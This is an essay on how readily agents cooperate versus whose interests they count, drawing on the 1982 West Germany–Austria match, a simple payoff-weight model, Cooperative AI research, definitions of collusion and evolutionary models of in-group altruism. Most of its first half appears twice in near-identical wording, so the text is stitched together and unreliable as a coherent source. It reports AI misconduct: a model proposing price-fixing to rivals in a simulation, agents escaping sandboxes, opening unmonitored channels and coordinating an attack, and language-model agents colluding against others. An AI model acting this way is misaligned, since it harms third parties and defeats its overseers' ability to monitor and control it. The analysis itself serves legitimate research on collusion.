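# Cooperative Disposition and the Scope of Cooperation

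## How readily an agent cooperates, and with whom

Cooperation is behavior that raises the joint welfare of the agents involved, though each often gives something up. An agent's cooperative disposition is how readily it accepts a loss, or forgoes a gain, to benefit a party it cooperates with. Its scope of cooperation is the set of parties whose gains and losses it takes into account when it acts. The two can vary independently, so an agent may be generous to a few parties and disregard everyone else. This is true of people, firms and states, and of AI systems that act alongside one another.

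A plain case is the football match between West Germany and Austria on 25 June 1982 in Gijón, Spain, the last in their World Cup group. Algeria, their rival for the two places in the next round, had finished its matches the day before, so both teams knew which results would suit them. West Germany needed a win. Austria would still finish ahead of Algeria unless it lost by three goals or more, according to *'Disgrace of Kansas City' loading?*, a 2026 Goal article on the tournament's format. West Germany scored in the tenth minute, and in the closing stages Austria did not try to attack. The match ended 1–0, both teams advanced, and Algeria went out on goal difference. FIFA, football's governing body, found that nobody had broken a rule. It then changed the schedule so that the last two matches in a group now kick off together.

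Both teams denied any agreement, and perhaps there was none. But each held back from trying for a better result (a draw would have put Austria top of the group), and each got the place it needed. Judged only on how well the two teams worked together, the match would get full marks, because that standard leaves out Algeria's loss.

An agent's insiders are the parties within its scope of cooperation, and its outsiders are the other parties its cooperation affects. Studies of people use the terms "in-group member" and "out-group member". Parochial cooperation benefits insiders and ignores or harms outsiders, while universal cooperation takes account of every party it affects.

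### Putting weights on other parties' payoffs

A small model keeps disposition and scope apart. Suppose an agent chooses whichever act gives the highest value of

V = u + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

where u is the agent's own payoff, u₁, u₂ and so on are the payoffs of the other parties, and each w is the weight the agent puts on one unit of that party's payoff. A weight of 1 means that the agent cares as much about the party's payoff as about its own. The size of the insiders' weights is the agent's disposition. The list of parties with positive weights is its scope.

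Now suppose an act would lower the agent's welfare by 1, raise its partner's by 3 and lower an outsider's by 5, while doing nothing would leave everyone at zero. If the agent puts a weight of 0.2 on the partner's welfare and none on the outsider's, the act is worth 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 to it, so it does nothing. If the partner's weight rises to 0.5, the act is worth 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the agent goes ahead. It has become more cooperative in any ordinary sense of the word, but its choice now lowers total welfare by 3 (−1 + 3 − 5 = −3).

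A small change is enough to fix this case. With the partner's weight at 0.5, any outsider weight above 0.1 stops the act, because five times 0.1 cancels the 0.5 that the act would otherwise be worth to the agent. ("Outsider weight" is still a convenient name for this number when it is above zero, although strictly speaking the scope has then widened.) The outsider weight needed depends on the disposition. An agent that values its partner as much as itself will hold back only if its outsider weight is above 0.4.

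| Partner's weight | Outsider's weight | Value of the act to the agent | What the agent does | Change in total welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.4 | abstains | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | acts | −3 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | abstains | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | acts | −3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | abstains | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | acts | −3 |

An agent that gives the partner and the outsider the same positive weight, however large or small, never does this act, because the outsider loses more than the partner gains. The harm comes from giving the partner more weight than the outsider.

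A stronger disposition with a fixed narrow scope can do more harm, but it doesn't always. If the outsider had lost 1 instead of 5, the act would have raised total welfare by 1, and the agent with the weaker disposition would have passed up an improvement. Still, there is reason to expect the stronger disposition to do more harm fairly often. At a cost of 1, an agent with a partner weight of 0.2 helps only when the partner gains more than 5, so every act it takes on leaves the pair more than 4 better off and does net harm only if an outsider loses more than that. At a weight of 0.5, the agent helps whenever the partner gains more than 2. This includes acts that leave the pair only slightly more than 1 better off, which a much smaller loss to an outsider can outweigh. As the disposition rises, the agent therefore adds acts with smaller joint gains, without considering how they affect anyone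 else.

The last row of the table describes a different sort of agent, whose outsider weight is below zero. It counts the outsider's loss as a gain, so it does the harmful act even though its attachment to the partner is weak. Indifference (a weight of zero) and hostility (a weight below zero) produce the same conduct in many situations, and people call both bias or favouritism. They lead to different choices when the agent must give something up to do harm. If an agent could make the outsider lose 5 by giving up 0.3 itself, without benefiting the partner, an indifferent agent would refuse, but an agent with an outsider weight of −0.1 would accept because it values the outsider's loss at 0.5, which is more than the 0.3 it gives up.

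They also call for different remedies. If someone finds a harmless way to give the partner the same 3 that requires the agent to give up slightly less, the indifferent agent switches to it at once, while the hostile agent will give up as much as 0.5 more to keep using the harmful way. Seeing an agent harm an outsider while helping a partner therefore does not show whether it is indifferent or hostile. To tell, an observer needs a case in which the harm helps no insider, or in which an equally good harmless option was available.

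Ignorance also resembles indifference. An agent that gives outsiders generous weight but does not know about an outsider's loss will act as if that weight were zero. Unlike an indifferent agent, it will change its conduct when told about the loss.

The model is simplified. It assumes that payoffs can be compared across parties, since otherwise "total welfare falls by 3" would have no meaning. It holds weights fixed, although people come to like those who treat them well and stop liking those who don't. It also cannot represent an agent that refuses to injure bystanders whatever the gain. These omissions matter little here, because the model is used only to identify which quantity a given piece of evidence bears on.

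### Valuing others and expecting a return

So far the agent helps its partner because it cares, to some degree, how the partner fares. An agent with no such concern may cooperate just as reliably if it expects something back. For example, an agent may have every weight set to zero but expect the partner to return the favour later, with probability p, by an act that leaves the partner 1 unit worse off and the agent 3 units better off. The agent helps when 3p − 1 is positive, which means it thinks the chance of a returned favour is greater than one in three. The threshold for the partner's weight in the original example was also one third. Someone watching a long run of exchanged favours may be unable to tell whether an agent helps out of concern for its partner or because it expects something back.

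When cooperating no longer brings a return, as in a last meeting or when nobody will learn what the agent did, the trader stops cooperating but the friend continues.

Either motive can be narrow. Someone may love a family or a country and give nothing to anyone outside it. Someone who expects a return cooperates only with parties able to repay a kindness or punish an injury. If the two partners in the example each do the other one favour, each ends up 2 ahead and the outsider ends up 10 behind. The partners consider the outsider's loss only if the outsider can retaliate. Algeria could not retaliate, because it had already played its last match and could do nothing to change the result in Gijón. The two teams could cooperate against Algeria without liking each other or disliking Algeria.

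*Cooperation*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, raises the concern in its answers to review questions that an advanced AI system that cooperates for the sake of returns may come to prefer other AI systems as partners. People may take much longer than AI systems to return a favour, and a slow or uncertain repayment is worth less. The system could therefore exclude people without being hostile to them. The argument is based on how reciprocity works, and the textbook offers no observed cases.

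The difference between the motives matters when researchers describe the cooperative machines they want. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide to reducing catastrophic risks from AI, includes cooperation among its research problems. It suggests that advanced work might produce agents with cooperative dispositions, such as helping strangers, reciprocating help and having an intrinsic interest in others achieving their goals. Reciprocating help is what the trader does, while an intrinsic interest in others' goals is a positive weight. Helping strangers widens the scope of cooperation, but only by adding to the people who receive help. An agent could help every stranger who asked and still never consider the people made worse off by the help. The examples are only illustrations and end with "etc.", so the omission is not a serious fault, but it shows how easily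 a description of a good cooperator can leave out the third party.

The same passage gives a reason not to assume that every excluded party has been wronged. Hendrycks and Mazeika want cooperating AI systems to band together against egoistic or misaligned ones and to rein in those that seek power. Such cooperation, like that of a police force, deliberately works against someone. An agent with a positive outsider weight can still take part, because it counts what everyone else gains when the power-seeker fails as well as the harm to the power-seeker.

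### When better cooperation leaves others worse off

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which set out a research agenda for the field, defines problems of cooperation as those in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. It describes the problem of improving joint welfare as relatively well defined for any given situation and set of agents. That seems right, but someone has to choose the set of agents first, and this is where scope enters. If the set includes West Germany and Austria but not Algeria, the match in Gijón counts as a solved problem.

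Greater cooperative competence should, by definition, improve the welfare of those who cooperate, but it may harm those outside the group. For example, cryptocurrencies and hidden online markets with reputation systems help criminals cooperate. People also band together for what economists call rent seeking, which transfers value from society to themselves without producing any. Bidders in an auction collude to rig the price, and greater cohesion inside one country can endanger its rivals.

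Cooperation can also undermine competition that serves the public. Dafoe and colleagues point out that productive societies therefore forbid students to share answers in an exam and reviewers at scientific journals to solicit payment from authors. Firms that fix prices also cooperate at the public's expense. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) cites a report by the evaluation company Andon Labs that the language model Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to its rivals while running a simulated business.

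An agent may be skilled at arranging joint gains but seldom inclined to do so, or inclined but unskilled. In the model, skill reduces what the agent gives up to perform a cooperative act or increases what the partner gets from it, while disposition increases the weight the agent gives the partner. Either change leads the agent to perform more cooperative acts, but neither changes the weight it gives outsiders, so the worry that Dafoe and colleagues express about skill also applies to disposition.

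They are nonetheless optimistic on balance, and hypothesise that large and broadly distributed increases in cooperative competence tend to be good for welfare overall. One of their arguments is that cooperation benefits the cooperators directly and harms the excluded only as a second-order effect, so the gains will often dominate when the skill is widely shared. They concede that this argument depends on the context and call the matter an open question. A harm that arises as a second-order effect can still be large, as the example with payoffs of 1, 3 and 5 shows. Sharing the skill broadly does help outsiders, who can later become insiders in some other arrangement and may be better able to organise a defence, but it does not include them in the arrangement that harms them.

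Another of their arguments concerns coercion, which draws on many of the same skills as cooperation because an agent that understands others well can bargain with them or threaten them. They expect mutual improvements in coercion to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train keep their relative standing, while improvements in cooperation add up. They say this works best for coercion that only moves wealth from one party to another. For destructive capabilities they rely on deterrence and cite the restraint of nuclear powers. This is weak support, since a few decades without nuclear war could reflect luck as well as deterrence. More importantly, the argument assumes that the parties are roughly equal in strength, and outsiders to an arrangement are often weaker.

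Their historical argument is that larger cooperative structures have tended to do better than small parasitic or rivalrous ones. Single cells gave way to multicellular organisms, tribes to cities, and cities to states. This record shows groups getting bigger, but I don't think it shows the scope of cooperation becoming universal, because a large state can be as parochial as a tribe.

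## How readily an agent cooperates, and with whom

Agents cooperate when they act in ways that raise their joint welfare, often at some loss to each of them. An agent's cooperative disposition is how readily it accepts a loss, or gives up a gain, to benefit a party it cooperates with. Its scope of cooperation is the set of parties whose gains and losses it considers when it acts. The two can vary independently, so an agent may be generous to a few parties and disregard everyone else. This is true of people, firms and states, and of AI systems that act alongside one another.

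On 25 June 1982, for example, West Germany played Austria in Gijón, Spain, in the last match of their World Cup group. Algeria, their rival for the two places in the next round, had finished its own matches the day before, so both teams knew which results would suit them. West Germany needed to win. According to *'Disgrace of Kansas City' loading?*, a 2026 Goal article on the tournament's format, Austria would finish ahead of Algeria unless it lost by three or more goals. West Germany scored in the tenth minute, and Austria did not try to attack in the closing stages. The match ended 1–0, both teams advanced, and Algeria went out on goal difference. FIFA, football's governing body, found that nobody had broken a rule, but it then changed the schedule so that the last two matches in a group now kick off together.

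Both teams denied any agreement, and perhaps there was none. But each side held back from something it might have tried for (a draw would have put Austria top of the group), and each got the place it needed. Anyone judging only how well the two teams cooperated with each other would give the match full marks, because that standard leaves out Algeria's loss.

An insider is a party within an agent's scope of cooperation, and an outsider is a party outside that scope whom the cooperation affects. Studies of people call them "in-group members" and "out-group members". Parochial cooperation benefits insiders and ignores or harms outsiders. Universal cooperation takes account of every party it affects.

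### Putting weights on other parties' payoffs

A small model keeps disposition and scope apart. Suppose an agent chooses whichever act gives the highest value of

V = u + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

where u is the agent's own payoff, u₁, u₂ and so on are the payoffs of the other parties, and each w is the weight the agent puts on one unit of that party's payoff. A weight of 1 means that the agent cares as much about the party's payoff as about its own. The size of the insiders' weights is the agent's disposition. The list of parties with positive weights is its scope.

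Suppose an act reduces the agent's welfare by 1, raises its partner's by 3 and reduces an outsider's by 5, while doing nothing changes no one's welfare. If the agent gives its partner's welfare a weight of 0.2 and the outsider's no weight, it values the act at 0.2 × 3 − 1 = −0.4 and abstains. If the partner's weight rises to 0.5, the agent values the act at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 and goes ahead. The agent has become more cooperative in the ordinary sense, but its act reduces total welfare by 3 (−1 + 3 − 5 = −3).

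A small outsider weight is enough to fix this case. With the partner's weight at 0.5, any outsider weight above 0.1 stops the act, since five times 0.1 cancels the 0.5 that the act was otherwise worth to the agent. (We keep the term "outsider weight" for values above zero, although strictly speaking such values widen the scope.) The outsider weight needed depends on the disposition, and an agent that values its partner as much as itself will hold back only if that weight is above 0.4.

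| Partner's weight | Outsider's weight | Value of the act to the agent | What the agent does | Change in total welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.4 | abstains | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | acts | −3 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | abstains | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | acts | −3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | abstains | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | acts | −3 |

An agent that gives the partner and the outsider the same positive weight, however large or small, never does this act, because the outsider loses more than the partner gains. The damage comes from giving the partner more weight than the outsider.

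A stronger disposition with a fixed narrow scope can do more harm, but it does not always. If the outsider had lost 1 instead of 5, the act would have raised total welfare by 1, and the agent with the weaker disposition would have missed that improvement. There is still some reason to expect more harm from a stronger disposition. At a cost of 1, an agent with a partner weight of 0.2 helps only when the partner gains more than 5, so every act it takes leaves the pair more than 4 better off, and an outsider has to lose more than 4 before the act does net harm. At a weight of 0.5, the agent helps whenever the partner gains more than 2. Some of these acts leave the pair barely more than 1 better off, so a much smaller loss to an outsider makes them harmful on net. As the disposition rises, the agent therefore adds acts with smaller joint gains, without considering their effects on anyone else.

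The agent in the last row of the table has an outsider weight below zero. It counts the outsider's loss as a gain, so it does the harmful act even though its attachment to the partner is weak. Indifference (a weight of zero) and hostility (a weight below zero) produce the same conduct in many situations, but they differ when the agent has to give something up to cause harm. For example, if an agent could give up 0.3 to make the outsider lose 5, and the partner would gain nothing, an indifferent agent would refuse, but an agent with an outsider weight of −0.1 would accept because it counts the outsider's loss as a gain of 0.5.

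Indifference and hostility also call for different remedies. If someone finds a harmless way to give the partner the same 3 while giving up slightly less, the indifferent agent switches to it at once, but the hostile agent will give up as much as 0.5 more to keep using the harmful one. So an observer who sees an agent harm an outsider while helping a partner can't tell whether it is indifferent or hostile. To tell, the observer needs a case where the harm helps no insider, or where an equally good harmless option was available.

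Ignorance also resembles indifference. An agent with a generous outsider weight will act as if the weight were zero if it does not know about the outsider's loss. Once told about the loss, it will change its conduct, which an indifferent agent would not do.

The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that payoffs can be compared across parties, since otherwise "total welfare falls by 3" would have no meaning. It holds weights fixed, although people come to care more about those who treat them well and less about those who do not. It also cannot represent an agent that refuses to injure bystanders whatever the gain. It can still help to tell whether a given piece of evidence bears on the partner's weight, the outsider's weight or neither.

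### Valuing others and expecting a return

So far the agent has helped its partner because it cares, to some degree, how the partner fares. An agent with no such concern may cooperate just as reliably if it expects something back. If every weight is zero and the partner will later repay the favour with probability p, by an act that takes 1 from the partner and gives the agent 3, the agent helps when 3p − 1 is positive, that is, when it thinks the chance of repayment is better than one in three. The threshold for the partner's weight in the original example was also one third. Over a long run of exchanged favours, the two kinds of agent can look exactly alike to an observer. But when the agent can expect no return, as in a last meeting or where nobody will learn what it did, it keeps helping only if it cares about its partner.

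Affection and the expectation of a return can both limit whom an agent cooperates with. Someone may love a family or a country and give nothing to anyone outside it. Someone who cooperates only for a return will do so only with parties able to repay a kindness or punish an injury. If the two partners in the example each do the other one favour, and each favour leaves the outsider 5 worse off, each partner gains 2 and the outsider loses 10. Partners with this motive have reason to consider that loss only if the outsider can punish them for it. The two teams in Gijón did not have to like each other or dislike Algeria to cooperate in a way that harmed it. Algeria had already played its last match and could do nothing to affect the result.

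*Cooperation*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, raises a more specific concern about AI systems in its review answers. People may take much longer than AI systems to return a favour, so an advanced system that cooperates for the sake of returns may come to prefer other AI systems as partners. It could stop cooperating with people without being hostile to them, because a slow or uncertain return is worth less. This argument is based on how reciprocity works, not on observed behaviour.

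The difference between the motives matters when researchers describe the cooperative machines they want. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to reducing catastrophic risks from AI, include cooperation among their research problems. They hope for agents with cooperative dispositions, such as agents that help strangers, reciprocate help and have an intrinsic interest in others achieving their goals. A trader also reciprocates help, whereas an agent with an intrinsic interest in others' goals gives those goals positive weight. Helping strangers widens the scope of cooperation, but only by adding to the people who may receive help. An agent could help every stranger who asked and still never consider the people whom that help harms. The list of examples ends in "etc.", so the omission is minor, but it shows how easily a description of a good cooperator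 can leave out third parties.

The same passage gives a reason not to treat every excluded party as wronged. Hendrycks and Mazeika want cooperating AI systems to band together against egoistic or misaligned ones and to restrain those that seek power. This cooperation deliberately disadvantages the systems it targets. It is still compatible with a positive outsider weight, because an agent with a wide scope also counts what everyone else gains when the power-seeker fails.

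### When better cooperation leaves others worse off

Researchers in Cooperative AI have acknowledged the problem from early on. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020), which set out an agenda for the field, defines problems of cooperation as those in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. It describes the problem as relatively well defined for any given situation and set of agents. That seems right, but somebody has to choose the set of agents first. If the set includes only West Germany and Austria, the match in Gijón counts as a solved cooperation problem.

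Greater cooperative competence should, by definition, improve the welfare of those who cooperate, but it may harm outsiders. Cryptocurrencies, hidden online markets and those markets' reputation systems help criminals cooperate better. People also band together for what economists call rent seeking, which transfers value from society to themselves without producing any. Greater cohesion inside one country can endanger its rivals.

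Cooperation can also undermine competition that serves the public. Dafoe and colleagues point out that productive societies therefore forbid students from sharing answers in an exam and journal reviewers from soliciting payment. Price-fixing by firms is another example, and at least one AI agent has tried it in a business simulation. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) relays a report by Andon Labs that the language model Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to its rivals in Vending-Bench.

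Competence differs from disposition, since an agent may be skilled at arranging joint gains but seldom inclined to do so, or often inclined but unskilled. In the model, greater skill reduces what the agent gives up in a cooperative act or increases what the partner gets from it, while a stronger disposition increases the weight the agent gives the partner. Either change leads the agent to take on more cooperative acts without changing the weight it gives outsiders. Dafoe and colleagues' concern about skill therefore also applies to willingness.

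Dafoe and colleagues are nonetheless optimistic on balance. They hypothesise that large and broadly distributed increases in cooperative competence tend to be good for welfare overall. They argue that cooperators gain directly while the harm to the excluded is only a second-order effect, so the gains will often dominate if many parties acquire the skill. But a second-order harm can still be large, as the example with payoffs of 1, 3 and 5 shows. Broad distribution does help outsiders, who may later be insiders in some other arrangement and may be better able to organise a defence, but it gives them no say in the arrangement that harms them. Dafoe and colleagues concede that their argument depends on the context and call the matter an open question.

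Their hypothesis must also account for coercion, which draws on many of the same skills, since an agent that understands others well can bargain with them or threaten them. They expect mutual improvements in coercion to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train keep their relative standing, while improvements in cooperation add up. But improvements in coercion cancel out only if the parties improve at a similar rate, and the outsiders to an arrangement are often the weaker side.

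Their evidence is that, historically, larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than small parasitic or rivalrous ones. Single cells gave way to multicellular organisms, tribes to cities, and cities to states. This record shows groups getting bigger, but it is weaker evidence that the scope of cooperation becomes universal, since a large state can be as parochial as a tribe and do more damage. Dafoe and colleagues themselves think that competition between groups plausibly drove all of these transitions. They suggest that strong competition between groups may therefore be a good way to teach AI agents to cooperate, and that it may then be hard to train cooperative skill without also training skill in coercion and competition.

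Design choices partly determine how much weight an artificial agent gives to others' payoffs. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more of it. If the reward is the summed payoff of a fixed team, whoever chooses the team also limits the scope of the agent's cooperation. Researchers then compare the resulting systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Hendrycks and Mazeika observe that good benchmarks make research goals concrete and spur large community efforts. It therefore matters whose payoffs the scoring rule counts.

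### What counts as collusion

Cooperation at a third party's expense is usually called collusion, though researchers disagree on what the term covers. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) formally defines collusion between learning agents as acting to benefit jointly at a victim's expense. The definition compares two ways everyone might behave, a baseline and an alternative. The alternative is weakly collusive if there are at least two colluders, who each expect a higher payoff than under the baseline, and every victim expects a lower one. It is strongly collusive if, in addition, both the baseline and the alternative are Nash equilibria, meaning that no single agent could do better by changing only what it does.

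By this test, the original act with payoffs of 1, 3 and 5 is parochial cooperation but not collusion, because it leaves the agent 1 worse off. Two partners who trade such favours are colluding if the baseline is that neither helps the other. Whether an act counts as collusion depends heavily on the baseline, which the definition leaves to whoever applies it.

Foxabbott and colleagues leave out two usual elements of collusion, secret agreement and intention, because the harm is the same without them. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) keeps secrecy, defining collusion as secret coordination that departs from the system designer's intended rules and benefits the colluders at others' expense. Gijón fits that definition poorly, since nobody established a secret and FIFA found no breach, but Algeria was no better off for that. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that it is hard to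 ascribe any intent to a simple trading algorithm, and broadly describes AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems.

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. They argue that harm to third parties matters whether or not the agents gain from it. A test of joint benefit assumes that each agent has a known payoff, and it is not clear that large language models have coherent preferences at all. Their example is a 2026 incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes, set up unmonitored communication channels, and coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face. The attack harmed Hugging Face, but it did not obviously benefit the agents, except as measured by the goals OpenAI had set them.

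Rose and colleagues therefore define collusion by conduct instead of payoffs. Under their working definition, a group colludes when its members have communicated, if only by observing one another's past actions, and then take actions that an outside party, such as the platform's operator, classes as harmful. This covers the Hugging Face attack without any guess at what the agents wanted. But it leaves the operator to decide what counts as harm, and an operator may overlook outsiders too. *Colosseum* (2026) has a similar limit. It defines collusion as a coalition steering a system away from the objective its designers gave it, whether or not there is a victim. If that objective omits some party's interests, a team that faithfully pursues it at that party's expense does not count as colluding.

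Some experimental evidence supports the view that colluders' gains need not match the harm they do. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), pairs of language-model agents colluded against two others in Cleanup, a game in which agents collect apples, share the upkeep of a river and can freeze an adjacent agent for several steps. The harm came mainly from suppressing the victims, whereas in another game, Liar's Bar, the colluders' own gains were the larger part. This split is an interpretation of the play, and no agent explicitly pursued either component. A small gain is not the same as no gain, but a rule that collusion requires every colluder to profit could miss such cases.

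The broader definition is plainly better for someone guarding a company's servers. For questions about scope, however, there is a case for limiting "collusion" to joint conduct that benefits the participants at an outsider's expense. Harm that brings the participants no benefit is no less serious, but it needs a different explanation. The agents may have given outsiders' interests a negative weight, or they may have pursued a goal while giving no weight to anyone harmed along the way.

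## Evolutionary models of cooperation within groups

Natural selection partly determines how much weight people and other animals put on each other's welfare. Biologists call an act altruistic if it lowers the actor's fitness (roughly, the number of offspring it leaves) and raises another's. A tendency to act this way should die out unless its benefits go mostly to others who share it or come back to the actor later. Lehmann and Keller, in *The evolution of cooperation and altruism*, note that biologists generally explain helping between relatives by kin selection, while many other models deal with helping between non-relatives. In most of these explanations, helping survives because some recipients get more of it than others, so explanations of a cooperative disposition usually also imply a limit on its scope.

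### Relatives, repeat partners and reputations

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when selection favours helping a relative. In its simplest form, Hamilton's rule is

rb > c

where c is the helper's loss of fitness, b is the recipient's gain, and r is their relatedness, which is ½ for full siblings, ¼ for half-siblings and ⅛ for first cousins. Take the act from the earlier example, which takes 1 from the agent, gives its partner 3 and takes 5 from an outsider, and suppose these are numbers of offspring. Leaving the outsider aside, selection favours doing this for a full sibling, because ½ × 3 − 1 = 0.5. It does not favour doing it for a half-sibling, because ¼ × 3 − 1 = −0.25.

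*Family ties*, a paper on households and kinship, gives a version of the rule that covers everyone the act affects. It multiplies each other party's gain or loss by that party's relatedness to the actor, adds the results and subtracts the actor's own loss. Relatedness takes the place of the weights in the model of V. If the outsider is unrelated to the actor, its loss of 5 is multiplied by 0 and the act still spreads, but if the outsider is a first cousin, the sum is ½ × 3 − ⅛ × 5 − 1 = −0.125 and selection works against the act.

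So close kin are inside the scope of cooperation, and everyone else is outside it, however much they lose. This holds even when a whole population is closely related, because *Family ties* measures r against the population average, which gives an average member a relatedness of zero. Someone less related to the actor than average has negative relatedness, and selection can then favour harming them even if this reduces the actor's own fitness somewhat, though the effect is tiny in a large population. *Family ties* also warns against attributing every gift between relatives to kin selection, since the rule also depends on how much the giver can spare and how much the recipient needs.

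Unrelated animals can still gain by trading favours, an idea that Robert Trivers introduced in 1971. Suppose two agents can each help the other once a round, at a cost c = 1 to the helper and a benefit b = 3 to the recipient, and after every round they meet again with probability δ. Each permanently stops helping if the other fails to help. Two agents who always help each earn 2 a round, or 2/(1 − δ) in expectation. One that refuses gets 3 once and then nothing. Helping is therefore better when 2/(1 − δ) > 3, which means δ > 1/3. The general condition is δ > c/b, the same as for a single returned favour.

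In models of reciprocity, cooperation depends only on the prospect of a return, not on relatedness. Vampire bats, for instance, share meals with unrelated members of their group but not with bats outside it.

Reputation allows people to benefit from helping someone they will never meet again, because a stranger who has heard about the help can reward it. The recipient can be poor, dying or about to leave the country. The reward depends on who keeps track of people's behavior and what they admire. A merchant who deals honestly with other merchants but cheats foreigners may keep an excellent reputation if only the merchants keep track. Where the audience admires people who injure a rival group, people can also improve their reputations by injuring that group.

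### Competition between groups

Groups of altruists may also do better than groups of selfish individuals. According to *Parochial Altruism* (Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann, 2016), the idea that generosity within groups and aggression between them evolved together goes back to Darwin. A small example shows that generosity does not need aggression to evolve. Suppose everyone in a group of ten would have 10 offspring, but each altruist gives up 1 of its own, which adds 5 to the group, shared equally among all ten members.

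| Group | Offspring per altruist | Offspring per non-altruist | Altruists before | Altruists after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 altruists, 2 others | 13 | 14 | 80% | 78.8% |
| 2 altruists, 8 others | 10 | 11 | 20% | 18.5% |
| Both together | – | – | 50% | 51.7% |

Altruists' share falls within each group but rises in the population as a whole, because the group with more altruists grows faster. This effect disappears if individuals mix so much between generations that every group has the same share of altruists. It also disappears if each group's land can feed only a fixed number of people, such as ten, because the group with more altruists then has no room for its extra children.

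In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) built a model in which a generous group can expand only onto another group's land.

### How altruism and war could spread together

In Choi and Bowles's model, each individual inherits two traits. One determines whether it is altruistic towards its own group, and the other whether it is parochial (hostile to other groups) or tolerant of them, so there are four types of individual.

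| Type | Contributes to its group | Gains from peaceful contact | Fights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parochial altruist | yes | no | yes |
| Tolerant altruist | yes | yes | no |
| Parochial non-altruist | no | no | no |
| Tolerant non-altruist | no | yes | no |

Only parochial altruists fight, because parochial non-altruists dislike outsiders but will not risk their lives for the group. The simulated population has 20 groups of 26 adults. Choi and Bowles chose these sizes to resemble human life before about 7,000 years ago.

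At the start of each generation, every group meets another. The chance that the meeting is peaceful is the share of tolerant members in one group multiplied by the share in the other. If 90% of each group is tolerant, the chance is 81%, and if half of each is tolerant, it is 25%. In a peaceful meeting, parochial members gain nothing, while each tolerant member gains 0.001 for every tolerant member of the other group, or 0.026 if all 26 are tolerant.

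A hostile meeting turns into a war with a probability equal to the gap between the two groups' shares of fighters, so evenly matched groups do not fight. War kills 14% of the fighters on both sides. If the side with more fighters wins, it also kills a fraction of the surviving losers equal to 2.5 times the gap. With a gap of 20 percentage points, half of the losing group's remaining members die, and the winners' offspring move in to replace them. If the side with more fighters does not win, the war is a draw and only fighters die.

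The members of each group then share a public good. An altruist gives up 0.01 in payoff to produce 0.02, which is divided among all 26 members, so it gets back less than 0.001. Members then pair off at random within the group and have children in proportion to their payoffs. A quarter of the new generation moves to other groups at random, and a few children mutate. Parents pass on altruism and hostility independently, so inheritance doesn't link the two traits.

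Tolerant altruists do badly here. They contribute to the public good at a loss to themselves, and because a group cannot outgrow its land, their generosity gives it no advantage over other groups. Parochial non-altruists also do badly, since they give up the gains from peaceful contact but don't fight. A parochial altruist bears both losses and may also die in battle. Choi and Bowles calculate that it would usually have more offspring on average if it were another type, even counting its share in a victory.

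Conquest allows altruism and hostility to outsiders to persist together, because groups with many parochial altruists take land from groups with few. Evenly matched groups avoid war, so fighters mostly defeat groups with fewer fighters, and their victories make room for the children of other fighters. Hostility leads to wars and altruism makes people willing to fight in them, so each trait makes the other beneficial to the group.

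In the simulations, the population spends most of its time in one of two conditions. In the warlike one, about two-thirds of individuals are parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings between groups are hostile. In the peaceful one, only 4% are parochial altruists, 24% of meetings are hostile, and most individuals are tolerant non-altruists. Chance can shift the population from peace to war in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, and can also shift it back. Larger groups and more migration make parochial altruists rarer, because both reduce the between-group differences that conquest depends on.

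The two conditions fit the distinction between disposition and scope fairly well. Members of the warlike population are generous within a narrow scope, while members of the peaceful one deal with a wider set of parties but do not help others at their own expense. They get on with outsiders because they benefit from it. Individuals who are both generous and tolerant are uncommon in either population. But this result comes partly from Choi and Bowles's decision to fix the size of groups. They say that their setting is quite unfavourable to altruism, and they leave out another way for it to spread, in which altruistic groups send out more emigrants. In the earlier example, where groups could grow, altruism spread without any war.

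The model also uses a single trait for both refusing peaceful contact and being willing to attack. A group that traded with its equals and attacked only weaker neighbours would gain from both, but no combination of the model's two traits produces such a group. The simulations therefore leave open whether war favours people who want outsiders to suffer or people who merely disregard their suffering.

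### Helping those who share a tag

Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006) presents a model without war. Agents live on a 50-by-50 grid, and each inherits a visible tag in one of four colours, a rule for treating neighbours of its own colour, and a rule for treating neighbours of other colours. Each rule is either to help or not to help, so the possible strategies are to help everyone, only one's own colour, only other colours, or nobody.

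In each period an agent starts with a 12% chance of reproducing. It then meets each of its neighbours, up to four in all. Helping a neighbour lowers the agent's chance of reproducing by 1 percentage point and raises the neighbour's by 3. An agent that reproduces places its child on an empty site next to it, and the child inherits all three traits, apart from occasional mutations. Every agent then has a 10% chance of dying, and newcomers with random traits keep arriving. The agents remember nothing, so they cannot trade favours or build reputations.

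After 2,000 periods about three-quarters of the agents help only their own colour. If selection made no difference, it would be about a quarter.

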